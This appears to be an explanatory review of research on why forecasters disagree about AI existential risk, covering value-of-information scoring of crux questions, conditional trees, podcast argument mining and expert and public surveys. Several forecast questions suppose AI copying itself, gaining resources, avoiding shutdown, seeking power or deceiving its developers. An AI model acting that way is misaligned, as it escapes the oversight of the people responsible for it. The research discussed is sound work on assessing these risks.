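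The project offers some evidence on whether the groups differ in their attitude to theory. If most people who had thought carefully about AI safety agreed on a theoretical solution by 2030, the median concerned forecast would fall to 2%, while the median skeptic forecast would stay at 0.10%. This suggests that concerned participants trust theory even when it is reassuring, and don't just use it to defend a high forecast. But experts chosen by the concerned group would decide whether such a solution existed, so the answers may also reflect trust in colleagues.

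Other evidence makes the contrast less sharp. Concerned participants also used historical precedents, and one changed a forecast after checking the record of extinct human species. Skeptics used a many-step argument when they multiplied the probabilities of everything that would have to go wrong. The groups may disagree more about which part of history AI resembles than about whether to trust history or theory.

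A direct test would give both groups a different dispute, in which the superforecasters predicted a break with precedent. If the superforecasters still distrusted long arguments and the concerned participants still favored them, the difference would be general. If the groups swapped styles, the first reader's explanation would be right. Rosenberg and colleagues list a similar question for future research. They also wonder whether the groups differed in personality, since the skeptics spent more time on each question and met more deadlines, and so may have been more conscientious. It is equally possible that people who worked on AI were busy in the spring of 2023.

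### Limits of the evidence

Open Philanthropy had an unusually large role for a funder. Its staff recommended or approved the experts in the concerned group and suggested reading for the skeptics, and a panel of its researchers would decide whether AI had caused a catastrophe. Half of the panel would work on global health and well-being, which makes a shared outlook somewhat less likely. This doesn't show that the funder influenced anyone's forecast, but the project largely tested the case for AI risk as people in Open Philanthropy's network understood it. Researchers who worry about AI for other reasons might have agreed with the skeptics on different points.

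Each group had only 11 people, so one or two different recruits could have changed its median noticeably. Members of the same group also disagreed widely with one another, so the labels "skeptic" and "concerned" cover many distinct views. Participants often described their forecasts as speculative, and nobody has shown that people can forecast technological change accurately over many decades.

The conditional forecasts raise further doubts. Participants mostly understood the task, since the researchers discarded only 13 of 647 sets of forecasts as inconsistent or implausible, but their answers could still be unstable. The researchers asked what people would forecast if AI caused two disasters by 2030, the first killing at least 10,000 people or doing $1 billion of damage, and the second at least ten times worse. When concerned participants spent no more than ten minutes on this question,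 their median chance of an existential catastrophe was 37%, up from their starting figure of 25%. When they spent about an hour, the median was 17%. One participant gave 90% and another gave 6%, so even the median from the longer exercise is a poor guide to what the group thought.

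## Measuring how much a crux matters

Participants in the 2023 project easily thought of questions that might divide them, but most of those questions mattered little to anyone. Rosenberg and colleagues learned this by scoring each question in two ways. *Value of information* is how much a person expects the answer to change their own forecast. *Value of discrimination* is how much the answer should narrow or widen the gap between two people's forecasts.

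### From 250 ideas to 37 questions

The researchers and participants collected about 250 ideas from calls and forum threads. Every two weeks the researchers picked around 11 of the most promising, quickly turned them into questions with definite answers, and asked everyone to spend about ten minutes on each. This produced 33 questions. The researchers also wrote four questions more carefully, and participants spent about an hour on each. Three of these were new versions of ten-minute questions. The fourth, about explosive economic growth by 2070, was the only one of the 37 whose answer would not be known by about 2030.

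Vague worries had to be made much more specific before anyone could forecast them. For example, the worry that AI might start seeking power became a question about whether developers would try to disable a system that had cost them at least $10 million, after it took any action on a fixed list. The list included taking control of a bank account and manipulating people into acting for it.

For each question, participants estimated the chance of the event and the chance of existential catastrophe if the event happened. The researchers calculated each participant's forecast of catastrophe if the event did not happen.

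### Value of information

A question is informative if its answer could move a forecast a long way and if that answer is reasonably likely. Write C for the event and U for the catastrophe. The formula is

VOI = P(C) × D(P(U if C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U if not C), P(U)).

D measures the distance from an old forecast *q* to a new one *p*:

D(p, q) = p × log(p/q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

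Suppose a forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. D is then the improvement in score that someone who now believes *p* expects from reporting *p* instead of *q*. Rosenberg and colleagues used logarithms because many participants gave very low forecasts. They thought a move from 0.1% to 0.2% often meant more than a move from 15% to 18%.

Take the forecaster from the first section, here called Alice, who would go from 20% to 28% if a dangerous AI ability appears (a 35% chance) and to 15.7% if it doesn't. With base-10 logarithms, D is 0.00797 for the rise and 0.00267 for the fall, so

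VOI = 0.35 × 0.00797 + 0.65 × 0.00267 = 0.0045.

The same number is the expected drop in the *entropy* of Alice's forecast. Entropy is a measure of uncertainty that is zero when a person is sure and highest at 50%:

H(p) = −p × log(p) − (1 − p) × log(1 − p).

Alice's entropy is 0.2173 now. It would rise to 0.2575 if the ability appeared, because her probability of catastrophe would then be 28%, which is closer to 50%, and fall to 0.1887 if it didn't. The weighted average is 0.2128, which is 0.0045 lower than her current entropy. The most she could gain is the full 0.2173, by learning for certain whether the catastrophe would happen, so the question is worth about 2% of the maximum. That would have put it among the best questions in the study for a typical concerned participant.

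The maximum score depends heavily on a person's initial probability. It is 0.24 for someone at 25% but 0.0034 for someone at 0.1%, because that person is already almost sure of the outcome. Comparing raw scores would make nearly every question look unimportant to skeptics, so comparing shares of the maximum is fairer.

### Value of discrimination

The forecasting question that best narrowed the gap between the two camps was whether an evaluation group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources, and avoid being shut down outside a controlled environment. The group could be ARC Evals (now called METR), which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar organization.

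Rosenberg and colleagues calculated a score for each of the 121 pairs of one skeptic and one concerned participant. The pair with the median score was Blake, a skeptic, and Yael, who was concerned.

| | Now | If evaluators find these abilities | If they don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blake's risk of catastrophe | 0.20% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Yael's risk of catastrophe | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% |
| Gap in percentage points | 22.7 | 30.3 | 19.2 |
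| Gap on a logarithmic scale | 0.493 | 0.696 | 0.401 |

Blake gave the finding a 15% chance and Yael gave it 31.5%. The researchers combined the two by multiplying the odds and taking the square root, which gives 22.2%. Plain averaging then leaves an expected gap of

0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 = 21.7 points.

The report gives 21.48 points because it measures disagreement differently. For forecasts *a* and *b*, its measure is

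D(a, b) + D(b, a),

or what each person would gain by adopting the other's forecast if the other were right. This produces the last row of the table. The expected value after the answer is about 0.466, or 5.35% less than 0.493, and taking 5.35% off 22.7 points gives 21.48.

Blake and Yael's forecasts are expected to move closer only if evaluators don't find these abilities. If evaluators do find them, both become more worried, but Yael's forecast rises so much more that the gap widens. The median skeptic's forecast would rise from about 0.1% to 1% after such a finding, but the median skeptic gave the finding only a 1% chance. It is more likely that the two groups would move closer because years pass without the finding and concerned people become somewhat less worried.

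The narrowing also depends on Blake and Yael disagreeing about how likely the finding is. Nobody can consistently expect their own forecast to rise or fall on average, so if both had given the finding the same chance, the expected gap would have stayed at 22.7 points, as it did in the second case of Ana and Ben. With the chances they actually gave, the expected gap is still 22.7 points if we use Yael's 31.5%, and 20.9 if we use Blake's 15%. The 5% improvement comes from using a compromise probability that neither of them holds, and someone who trusts Yael's judgment has little reason to expect it.

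This helps explain a pattern in the scores. Skeptics usually thought dramatic events, good or bad, were less likely than concerned participants did, so the compromise probability is usually lower than the concerned participant's own. If the event is bad news, the lower probability makes relief more likely than the concerned participant expects, which tends to narrow the gap. If it is good news, disappointment becomes more likely, which tends to widen the gap.

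The strongest *divergent crux*, a question whose answer should move people further apart, was whether at least three of five alignment researchers (Paul Christiano, Nate Soares, Neel Nanda, Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah) would say by 2030 that they had halved their estimates of the risk. The median pair on this question was Riley, who put the risk at 30%, and Claire, who put it at 0.0000001%. Riley saw a 20% chance that at least three of the researchers would say this, and would move to 15% if they did and 33.8% if they didn't. Claire saw a 1% chance and would not move either way. The compromise between their forecasts is just under 5%, so the researchers probably won't say this and Riley will probably become more worried. On the logarithmic scale, the pair's disagreement should grow by about 10%.

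### Which questions mattered to whom

The first two columns of figures below show the median value of information in each group, as a share of the maximum. The last column shows the expected change in disagreement for the median pair.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned | Skeptics | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 1.35% | 0.90% | 5.4% narrower |
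| A robot assembles a detailed model car | 0.46% | 0.00% | 2.8% narrower |
| Two major powers are officially at war for a year | 2.04% | 0.00% | 2.1% narrower |
| Developers try to disable a costly AI after it seeks power | 0.38% | 0.04% | 2.0% narrower |
| The computing power needed for top results in a field of AI falls 100-fold in a month | 0.06% | 0.00% | 1.4% narrower |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 0.43% | 1.15% | 0.6% narrower |
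| Top superforecasters are 90% sure that technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 0.00% | 0.45% | No change |
| The US and China belong to a body that sets AI safety standards | 0.71% | 0.03% | 0.9% wider |
| Most people who have studied alignment agree on a theoretical solution | 1.51% | 0.01% | 2.0% wider |
| The US adopts four of 12 proposed AI policies | 0.40% | 0.01% | 7.1% wider |
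| Three of five alignment researchers halve their estimates | 2.43% | 0.00% | 10.3% wider |

Rosenberg and colleagues ranked questions by their raw scores and found no overlap between the two groups' top five. The concerned group's top questions were mostly about alignment, while the skeptics' were about whether deadly technology was coming and whether AI would seek power, for instance by swinging an election on its own initiative. This fits the skeptics' doubts that AI would want to kill everyone or be able to.

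When the questions are ranked by share of the maximum, however, the evaluation question comes second for skeptics and near the top for concerned participants. Counting its ten-minute version, it was the best convergent crux for 49 of the 121 pairs, while the next question was best for only seven. The claim that the two sides had nothing in common is a little too strong, since both would learn something from the same test of AI systems. Concerned participants disagreed, though, about what a positive result would mean. Some thought it would show that danger was closer, and others found it reassuring that evaluators could catch such abilities in time.

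Six questions scored zero for the median person in both groups. One was whether the US economy would grow by at least 4% a year on average between 2023 and 2030. Many participants saw no clear link between growth and AI risk, and some pointed out that the US had grown that fast in the late 1990s without advanced AI. Another was whether AI would become politicized, with supporters of one party at least twice as likely as the other's to call it a top priority. Questions about government testing requirements and about AI systems that write academic articles and popular apps also scored zero.

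The question about whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070 had the highest score among concerned participants, at 8.9% of the maximum. They gave such growth a 43% chance, while skeptics gave it 2%. But across both groups, ten people would be more worried after such growth, eight would be less worried and four wouldn't change their forecasts. Some thought it would show that people could control powerful AI well enough to profit from it, and others thought it would show how powerful AI had become. People who argue about whether such growth is coming may not have noticed that they also disagree about whether it would be a bad sign.

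### Why each side waits for its own peers

For both groups, the most informative question that would be answered by 2030 was whether people like them would change their minds. Skeptics would respond to a change of opinion among superforecasters, and concerned participants to one among alignment researchers. The second most informative question for skeptics was also about superforecasters' opinions.

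Participants probably saw such a change of mind as a sign of new evidence (see the first section). They learn little from it when they distrust the reasoning of the people involved, who might have changed their minds for weak reasons. Asked about the alignment researchers, Gus, a skeptic, said it "would in reality depend on why they are changing their mind". Seven of the nine skeptics who answered that question would not have changed their own views at all.

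A more mundane explanation for the high scores is that a question about peers covers every development that might persuade them, including ones nobody has thought of, which gives it an advantage over a question about any single event. Most of the skeptics also belonged to the group of superforecasters whose median the question was about, so they were partly predicting whether they themselves would change their minds. Such a question can show whom a person trusts, but very little about which facts or events divide the two camps.

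Some participants may also defer to their peers. Researchers could test for this by asking participants to imagine that their peers have changed their minds and published unconvincing reasons for doing so. Anyone whose forecast still changes is responding to the peers rather than to the evidence.

### Red flags and green flags

Value of information gives little weight to alarming events that people consider very unlikely. That makes sense for someone choosing what to study, but a government that wants early warning should also care about these *red flags*. *Green flags* are events that would bring great relief.

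The biggest red flag for skeptics was the pair of escalating AI disasters described in the previous section. These disasters would raise their median forecast from 0.1% to 1.3%, but they gave them only about a 0.25% chance. Their green flags had small effects. A collapse in AI investment to a quarter of its 2021 level would halve their median forecast to 0.05%, and an enforced six-month international pause would barely change it.

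A declared war between major powers would raise the concerned participants' median to 40%. Their strongest green flags were the theoretical solution to alignment and the change of heart among alignment researchers. Their median would also drop to 8% if someone built a capable language model that could never describe violence, whatever the prompt. The question required a solid theoretical explanation of why the model was safe, which several participants thought nobody could provide without understanding how language models work internally far better than anyone did in 2023. Few of them cared about the violence itself.

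### How far to trust the scores

The formula uses each person's own probabilities, so a skeptic who is sure nothing dramatic will happen expects to learn little. In an appendix, Rosenberg and colleagues recalculated the skeptics' scores using the concerned group's probabilities for each event. The evaluation question's median raw score increased by a factor of about 120, and its rank rose from eighth to second. If the concerned group is right about what evaluators will find, skeptics will probably change their minds much more than their original scores imply.

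The calculated "if not" forecasts are another weak point. Suppose someone at 20% thinks an event is 80% likely and says it would raise their forecast to 21%. For the numbers to average out to 20%, their forecast without the event must be 16%. The one-point rise may be just rounding, but it implies a four-point fall if the event doesn't happen. Participants' starting forecasts also drifted during the project. According to *adversarial-collab*, the Forecasting Research Institute's public archive of the study's data and code, the same person may have a different overall forecast from one question to the next. Yael's was 22.9% for the evaluation question and 17.5% for the robot question.

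We also can't add up the scores, because some of the events tend to occur together. An AI that can copy itself and avoid shutdown is also more likely to write and release better AI without permission, and nobody in the 2023 project said what they would forecast if both happened. Nearly all of these questions will have answers by the end of 2030, but we can't tell from the 5% figure for the best single question how much of the disagreement the whole set could remove.

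With 11 people in each group, luck also affected the rankings. Rosenberg and colleagues checked this by repeatedly drawing 11 people at random from each group, allowing repeats, and ranking the questions again. The questions about explosive growth and the alignment researchers' views stayed near the top for concerned participants. For skeptics, the superforecaster question ranked above each of the others in about three-quarters of the samples, but the order of the rest was largely due to chance.

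Each participant's best question was worth 9.5% of the maximum for the median skeptic and 5.3% for the median concerned participant. These figures are probably too high, because the highest of more than 30 noisy scores tends to be high partly by chance.

A question's wording made a large difference to its score. Both groups thought it important whether AI systems with different goals would all tend to seek resources and self-preservation. Yet a question about published demonstrations of this tendency scored zero, because participants thought such demonstrations were easy to produce or couldn't tell what would count as one. Even the evaluation question is ambiguous, because an AI might "avoid shutdown" by renting servers from several companies so that one copy always survives, or by breaking into well-defended data centers, which would be far more alarming.

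The policy question shows how unstable the answers could be. When participants spent ten minutes on whether the US would adopt at least four of the 12 proposals, the median skeptic said 15% and the median concerned participant said 65%. When they spent an hour on whether it would adopt at least five, the median skeptic said 50% and the median concerned participant said 36%. Adopting five is harder, even with a slightly later deadline, but the median skeptic's estimate more than tripled. At first, the question was expected to widen the median pair's disagreement by 7%. In the hour-long version, the expected effect was almost nothing.

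A more basic objection is that two people may divide up the future differently. *conditional forecasting as model parameterization*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the 2023 method as asking many conditional questions about one outcome and comparing which ones matter to whom. It suggests that a person could also borrow someone else's whole breakdown of the problem and fill in their own probabilities. Garfinkel and Kokotajlo did this with Carlsmith's premises, and Garfinkel found that the result didn't match his overall judgment. Such a mismatch can reveal that someone thinks in different terms, which a score for a single question cannot.

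### Conditional trees

The 2023 project may have missed the best questions. The Forecasting Research Institute had been working on a more systematic way to find them since May 2022. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes hour-long interviews with three superforecasters and 21 experts, most of whom worked on AI risk. Each interview produced a *conditional tree*, a simple Bayesian network in which every event changes the probability of the final outcome.

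1. The interviewee estimates the chance that AI will reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people by 2100.
2. They think of events that could happen by about 2030, have at least a 10% chance, and would change that estimate a lot. They choose one.
3. They assume it has happened and give a new estimate.
4. Still assuming it, they look for another event by about 2050, and then one by about 2070.

Ben might start with a 42% probability of AI catastrophe, raise it to 50% if an AI deceives its developers at great cost by 2030, and raise it again to 65% if AI then kills a million people by 2050. Because each step builds on the last, the interviewee has to describe a path to catastrophe instead of listing unrelated worries. The interviewer offered $1,000 to anyone whose interview led to one of the most valuable questions.

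The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters, who had all taken part in the 2023 project, spent about a minute scoring each one, and the researchers used these scores, along with other criteria, to choose which questions to study in more depth. The superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each of 13 questions from the interviews and ten popular AI questions from the forecasting websites Metaculus and Manifold. The table shows the five best questions from the interviews and the two best from the websites, with their average scores as a share of the maximum.

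| Event | Source | Score |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills over a million people by 2050, against everyone's intentions, and the world's response doesn't reduce the risk | Interviews | 6.34% |
| AI systems cut many people off from money, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs by 2030 | Interviews | 3.55% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years until 2030 | Interviews | 1.68% |
| Developers shut down an expensive AI by 2050 after it seeks power | Interviews | 1.59% |
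| Experts conclude by 2030 that pathogens able to cause extinction will soon be cheap and practical to make | Interviews | 1.37% |
| Researchers succeed at "superalignment", the alignment of AI smarter than people | Websites | 0.28% |
| AI passes a Turing test by 2030 under the rules of a public bet | Websites | 0.27% |

Nine of the 13 interview questions were more informative than all ten popular ones. Among questions with answers by 2030, the interview questions were nine times as informative on average, a statistically significant difference. Among those with later answers, they were 11 times as informative, but that difference could be due to chance.

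The comparison favored the interview questions. People on forecasting websites choose questions that interest them, and nobody had selected the popular ones for what they reveal about extinction. Most of the interview questions had passed a screening, done partly by the same eight people who later scored them. The researchers also included two questions chosen at random from the bottom half of the screening, and these ranked 13th and 20th out of 23. Two questions are weak evidence, but they suggest that the screening explains a good part of the interview questions' advantage.

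The averages can also depend heavily on a few people. The question about AI cutting people off from money and voting averaged 3.55% of the maximum score, largely because of one superforecaster, for whom it scored 25%. This person gave the event a 0.5% chance and would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. The scenario therefore accounted for half of their original estimate, since 0.5% of 10% is 0.05%. The 2023 study reported medians, which are not sensitive to such outliers, so its scores are not comparable with these.

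McCaslin and colleagues also surveyed 11 concerned experts, though only four to six of them answered any one question. Among the questions for 2030, the one about AI cutting people off from money and voting scored highest with both experts and superforecasters. Another question was whether any AI with broadly human-level abilities would meet certain tests of alignment by 2070. If none did, experts would be more worried, presumably because they pictured a powerful AI that had failed the tests. Superforecasters would be slightly less worried, perhaps because they pictured a world in which nobody had built an AI that capable.

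Another result suggests that it is hard to guess an opponent's cruxes. During the screening, five colleagues who knew the concerned experts well tried to predict which questions those experts would find informative, and they did poorly. For 2030, one of the questions picked at random from the bottom half came second when the experts themselves answered.

The study also began to examine questions in combination, whereas the 2023 work had considered them singly. Seven superforecasters estimated the risk of extinction under all 16 combinations of yes and no answers to four of the best questions. Their average starting estimate was 0.94%. It rose to 6.21% if AI caused a million deaths without an effective response and experts also thought extinction-level pathogens would soon be practical. It rose almost 11-fold if all four events happened and fell by about 70% if none did. So even superforecasters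 who doubt the danger can describe a future that would worry them a great deal. But the starting estimate was unstable. Months earlier the superforecasters' average had been 0.25%, and it rose mainly because one person went from 1% to 4.2%. The news or the exercise of imagining 16 futures may have caused this change.

Questions that are more informative to superforecasters may not better explain why they disagree with concerned experts. The comparison with popular questions measured only how much the skeptical superforecasters expected to learn, and there were too few experts to show reliably which answers would bring the two groups closer together. In August 2024 the institute put four of the most informative questions on Metaculus, a public forecasting website. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) pairs each one with the question about extinction. Forecasters estimate the probability of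 extinction under each answer, so nobody has to calculate the second estimate.

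## Surveys, transcripts and joint statements, 2024–2026

The 2023 project took two months of paid discussion among only 22 people. Since 2024, researchers have looked for quicker ways to find cruxes, and they have not all found the same one.

### Arguments from a podcast

The comparison of LeCun and Yampolskiy in the first section comes from a study by Koçak and colleagues of 491 Lex Fridman podcast episodes released between 2018 and March 2026. The podcast consists of long interviews, mostly about science and technology. Language models did most of the analysis.

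1. They summarized what each guest said about the risks and effects of AI.
2. They extracted each guest's conclusions and premises, including unstated premises, and sorted the premises into the five types listed in the first section.
3. They paired each optimistic conclusion on a topic with each pessimistic one from a different guest, and dropped the pair if one person could consistently hold both.
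4. In the remaining pairs, they looked for premises that contradict each other. They marked a contradiction as a *root* if settling the others would not make it disappear.

Two models, Claude and DeepSeek, did each step separately. A third, GPT-4.1, compared their answers with the source and made the final decision.

Conclusions actually conflicted in 82% of the 9,182 pairs on existential risk, but in only 37% of the 2,358 pairs on jobs. The table compares what guests talked about with what they disagreed about. Definitions make up the small remainder.

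| Type of premise | Existential risk: share of premises | Existential risk: share of roots | Jobs: share of premises | Jobs: share of roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal claims | 28.6% | 40.1% | 29.0% | 37.8% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% | 18.9% | 47.8% |
| Present facts | 38.6% | 19.0% | 33.8% | 7.5% |
| Evaluations | 16.6% | 11.1% | 15.8% | 6.7% |

Guests often mentioned facts but rarely disagreed about them. Causal claims were the largest source of disagreement about existential risk, and forecasts were the largest source for jobs. The two columns for each topic would match if guests had disagreed equally about everything they mentioned.

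The causal dispute over existential risk is largely about control. Twelve guests argued that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals that have no place for people. Ten optimists thought nobody has a credible near-term path to superintelligence, and others argued that AI lacks the drives that would make it dangerous because it was engineered rather than evolved. Koçak and colleagues call this split "emergence versus design". Pessimists expect AI's abilities and failures to surprise its makers, while optimists expect its makers to anticipate and control them.

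Optimists expect new jobs to replace the old ones, as they did after earlier inventions. Pessimists think AI will break this pattern because it can take over thinking as well. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and the investor Ray Dalio both expect AI to eliminate jobs. They disagree about whether the gains will spread widely and whether displaced workers will recover without government help. They also differ in their values, because Dalio thinks a transition that benefits people on average can still harm some of them enough to require urgent action.

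Two doctoral students checked the second step. They extracted arguments by hand from 30 of the summaries and then reviewed the models' versions. In November 2025, one or both students had reservations about 11 of 109 arguments. When they reviewed a newer version of the output in 2026, both accepted 196 of 200 without reservation. The second check used the same 30 summaries, so it may make the system look slightly better than it is. The students didn't review the later steps, which produced the shares in the table. The evidence for those steps is mainly how often the models' results agreed.

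A count of contradictions can't show how much each one matters. The guests gave no conditional forecasts, so a root disagreement that explains nearly all of the difference between two people's views counts the same as one that explains almost none of it.

The categories also split up distrust of untested theory, which was one of the main differences between the camps in 2023. The investor Marc Andreessen objected that nobody can test the arguments for existential risk. The models recorded his objection in three rows of the table, as a fact (the arguments lack testable hypotheses), a definition (such claims are not science) and an evaluation (extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof).

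Koçak and colleagues argue that their method shows onlookers much of what the 2023 project took months to find out. Both studies concluded that the dispute is mainly about forecasts and causes, not values. The podcast data also offer some support for the idea that people who predict a break with the past have more to explain. Pessimistic conclusions rested on an average of 5.9 premises and optimistic ones on 5.5, a small difference but probably not due to chance.

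### Tools and agents

A survey of AI experts found a split much like the one between emergence and design. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. About 10% responded. The 111 participants rated their agreement with nine statements, which Field based on objections AI researchers raised in earlier interviews.

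Experts who thought future AIs would be tools without goals of their own also tended to think people could always switch them off and that catastrophic risks were overstated. Those who expected advanced AIs to develop a drive for self-preservation were more likely to think researchers should worry about catastrophe. Field calls these views "AI as controllable tool" and "AI as uncontrollable agent".

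The survey shows which opinions go together, but not which one a person would have to give up before the others changed. Someone who regards AI as a tool might dismiss the risk for that reason, or might have come to that view because they already found the warnings far-fetched. At least a fifth of participants agreed both that catastrophic risks are generally overstated and that technical researchers should be concerned about them, since 43% agreed with the first statement and 77% with the second.

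Field suspects that some skepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research. One test was *instrumental convergence*, the idea that AIs with very different goals would all find it useful to pursue certain subgoals, such as preserving themselves. 63% of participants had never heard of it or knew only the name, and 21% knew it well or fairly well. (The paper's abstract says that only 21% had heard of it, which doesn't match the detailed results.)

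Experts who knew the idea were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23. Familiarity could therefore account for about 5% of the variation in their answers (the square of the correlation). Even that may not be an effect of knowledge, because people who worry about AI have more reason to read about it. About a tenth of the participants were safety researchers, mostly from the fellowship program that funded the survey, and their answers would strengthen the correlation whatever its cause.

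Field also gave each participant one of four short texts to read. Three were warnings, including an excerpt by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and the fourth was a news article about AI that didn't mention existential risk. Participants then rated the statements again, and their answers hardly changed, whichever text they had read. A few minutes of reading is a weak test of whether ignorance explains skepticism, but the skeptics in the 2023 project spent far longer on the subject and mostly remained skeptical, so unfamiliarity can't be the main reason for their doubts.

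### An hour at Harvard

People who are new to the subject seem to change their views more easily. On March 11, 2026, Nate Soares of MIRI gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard presenting the case that advanced AI would cause human extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned Soares for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports how 89 audience members answered the same survey before and after the event.

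The main question was how likely AI was to cause human extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from 40–60% to 60–80%. The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing about the subject before.

| Prior familiarity | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
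| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The fall among experts comes from two people and could easily be chance. Kestin and Soares speculate that experts could better appreciate the counterarguments, for instance that language models may understand human values because they learn from human writing. A simpler explanation for the whole pattern is that people learn little from hearing an argument they already know. Newcomers found the case convincing on first hearing, but this doesn't show that they would hold the same view after studying the replies.

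The audience had also chosen to attend a talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The audience's median estimate was about 50% before anyone spoke, compared with 5% in a 2023 survey of AI researchers that asked a similar question. The study had no comparison group, and the speaker whose arguments it tested was one of its two authors. People answered anonymously, but some may have given higher estimates afterward because they had just listened to Soares.

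This study and Field's found opposite relationships between familiarity and worry. Field's least familiar experts were the least concerned. At Harvard, familiarity was not clearly related to worry before the event, and afterwards the less familiar people were more worried. The most likely reason is that the two studies attracted different kinds of people, so neither shows how learning about AI risk affects people in general.

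### The pace of AI and its effects

Neither survey asked people what they would think if a disputed premise were true. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked this kind of question in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, but about the economy, not catastrophe. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy institutes, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public.

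Participants forecast the state of the US economy in 2030 and 2050, overall and under three scenarios for what AI can do by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost any freelance programming job that would take an experienced person five days. In the rapid scenario, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. Economists gave the slow, moderate and rapid scenarios average probabilities of 39%, 47% and 14%. Their median forecasts of annual growth in the five years to 2030 under these scenarios were 2.0%, 2.6% and 3.3%, respectively.

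In 2025 the economist Tom Cunningham argued that people who disagree about AI's economic impact disagree about the AI, not the economics. Karger and colleagues tested this with a *variance decomposition*. Variance measures how spread out the possible outcomes are, and is calculated as their average squared distance from the mean. If someone picks a forecaster at random and then draws an outcome from that person's forecast, part of the variance comes from each forecaster's own uncertainty and part from differences between forecasters. Each part can be split again into variance from which scenario happens and variance from the outcomes within a scenario.

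Suppose Ana forecasts 2.2% growth and Ben forecasts 3.0%. For simplicity, there are only two scenarios, and both people expect 2% growth if AI progress is slow.

- In case one, both expect 4% growth if progress is rapid, but Ana gives rapid progress a 10% chance and Ben gives it 50%.
- In case two, both give rapid progress a 40% chance, but Ana expects it to bring 2.5% growth and Ben expects 4.5%.

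Each is also unsure about growth within any scenario, by a standard deviation of one point, which is a variance of 1.

| Source of variance | Case one | Case two |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Disagreement about growth within a scenario | 0.00 | 0.40 |
| Each person's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Disagreement about which scenario will happen | 0.16 | 0.00 |
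| **Total** | **1.84** | **1.94** |

In case one, Ana and Ben's overall forecasts are each 0.4 points from their average of 2.6%, which contributes 0.4², or 0.16. Growth is two points higher if progress is rapid, so Ana's uncertainty about the scenario contributes 0.1 × 0.9 × 2², or 0.36, and Ben's contributes 0.5 × 0.5 × 2², or 1.00. The average of these two contributions is 0.68. In case two, their forecasts for rapid progress are each one point from the average of 3.5%. This difference matters only if progress is rapid, which has a 40% probability, so it contributes 0.4 × 1², or 0.40. Uncertainty about the scenario contributes 0.4 × 0.6 × 1.5², or 0.54.

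The economists' results look like case two. Here, *labor force* means the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one.

| Source of variance | Growth, 2030 | Growth, 2050 | Labor force, 2030 | Labor force, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty within a scenario | 78.7% | 75.3% | 85.2% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement within a scenario | 16.1% | 19.4% | 11.6% | 39.7% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about the scenario | 4.9% | 5.0% | 3.0% | 3.5% |
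| Disagreement about the scenario | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

Most of the variance comes from each economist's own uncertainty. The disagreement between economists is almost entirely about what capable AI would do to the economy. For growth in 2030, disagreement about these effects was about 50 times as large as disagreement about the pace of AI progress. In their written explanations, economists mostly discussed how slowly firms adopt new technology and obstacles such as aging populations and shortages of energy and chips.

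The method favors this result somewhat. Ana and Ben's overall forecasts are equally far apart in both cases, but the disagreement about effects scores 0.40 and the disagreement about pace scores only 0.16. Karger and colleagues also had to merge the slow and moderate scenarios, because they had asked for full ranges only for the rapid scenario and overall. Economists disagreed most about the probability of slow progress, with the middle half of answers running from 17% to 60%, and merging the scenarios counts this as disagreement about effects. But the growth forecasts for slow and moderate progress are only 0.6 points apart, so by a rough calculation this disagreement would account for only one or two percent of the total variance. Neither problem is nearly large enough to explain a factor of 50.

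The results for 2050 are less secure. The scenarios describe AI in 2030, so two economists who agree about 2030 can still expect very different AI in 2045, and the decomposition counts this as a disagreement about effects. This may be one reason disagreement within scenarios makes up so much more of the variance in the labor force forecasts for 2050. Karger and colleagues raise the related concern that two people who assume rapid progress may imagine different abilities. They think this had little effect because participants' written explanations mostly described similar systems.

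The study's outcomes were economic, so it bears on catastrophe only by analogy. Slow adoption is a good reason to doubt that AI will transform growth by 2030, but it is little evidence of whether a powerful AI would seek control. Similarly, both camps in the 2023 project expected powerful AI by 2100 but disagreed about what would follow. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey included questions about catastrophe under slow and rapid progress, so decomposing those answers in a similar way would be a more direct test.

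### AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology

Opponents can also write a joint statement of what they agree on. In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and quickly becomes superintelligent. The same month, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University published *AI as Normal Technology*, which argues that AI will change the world gradually, as electricity and the internet did.

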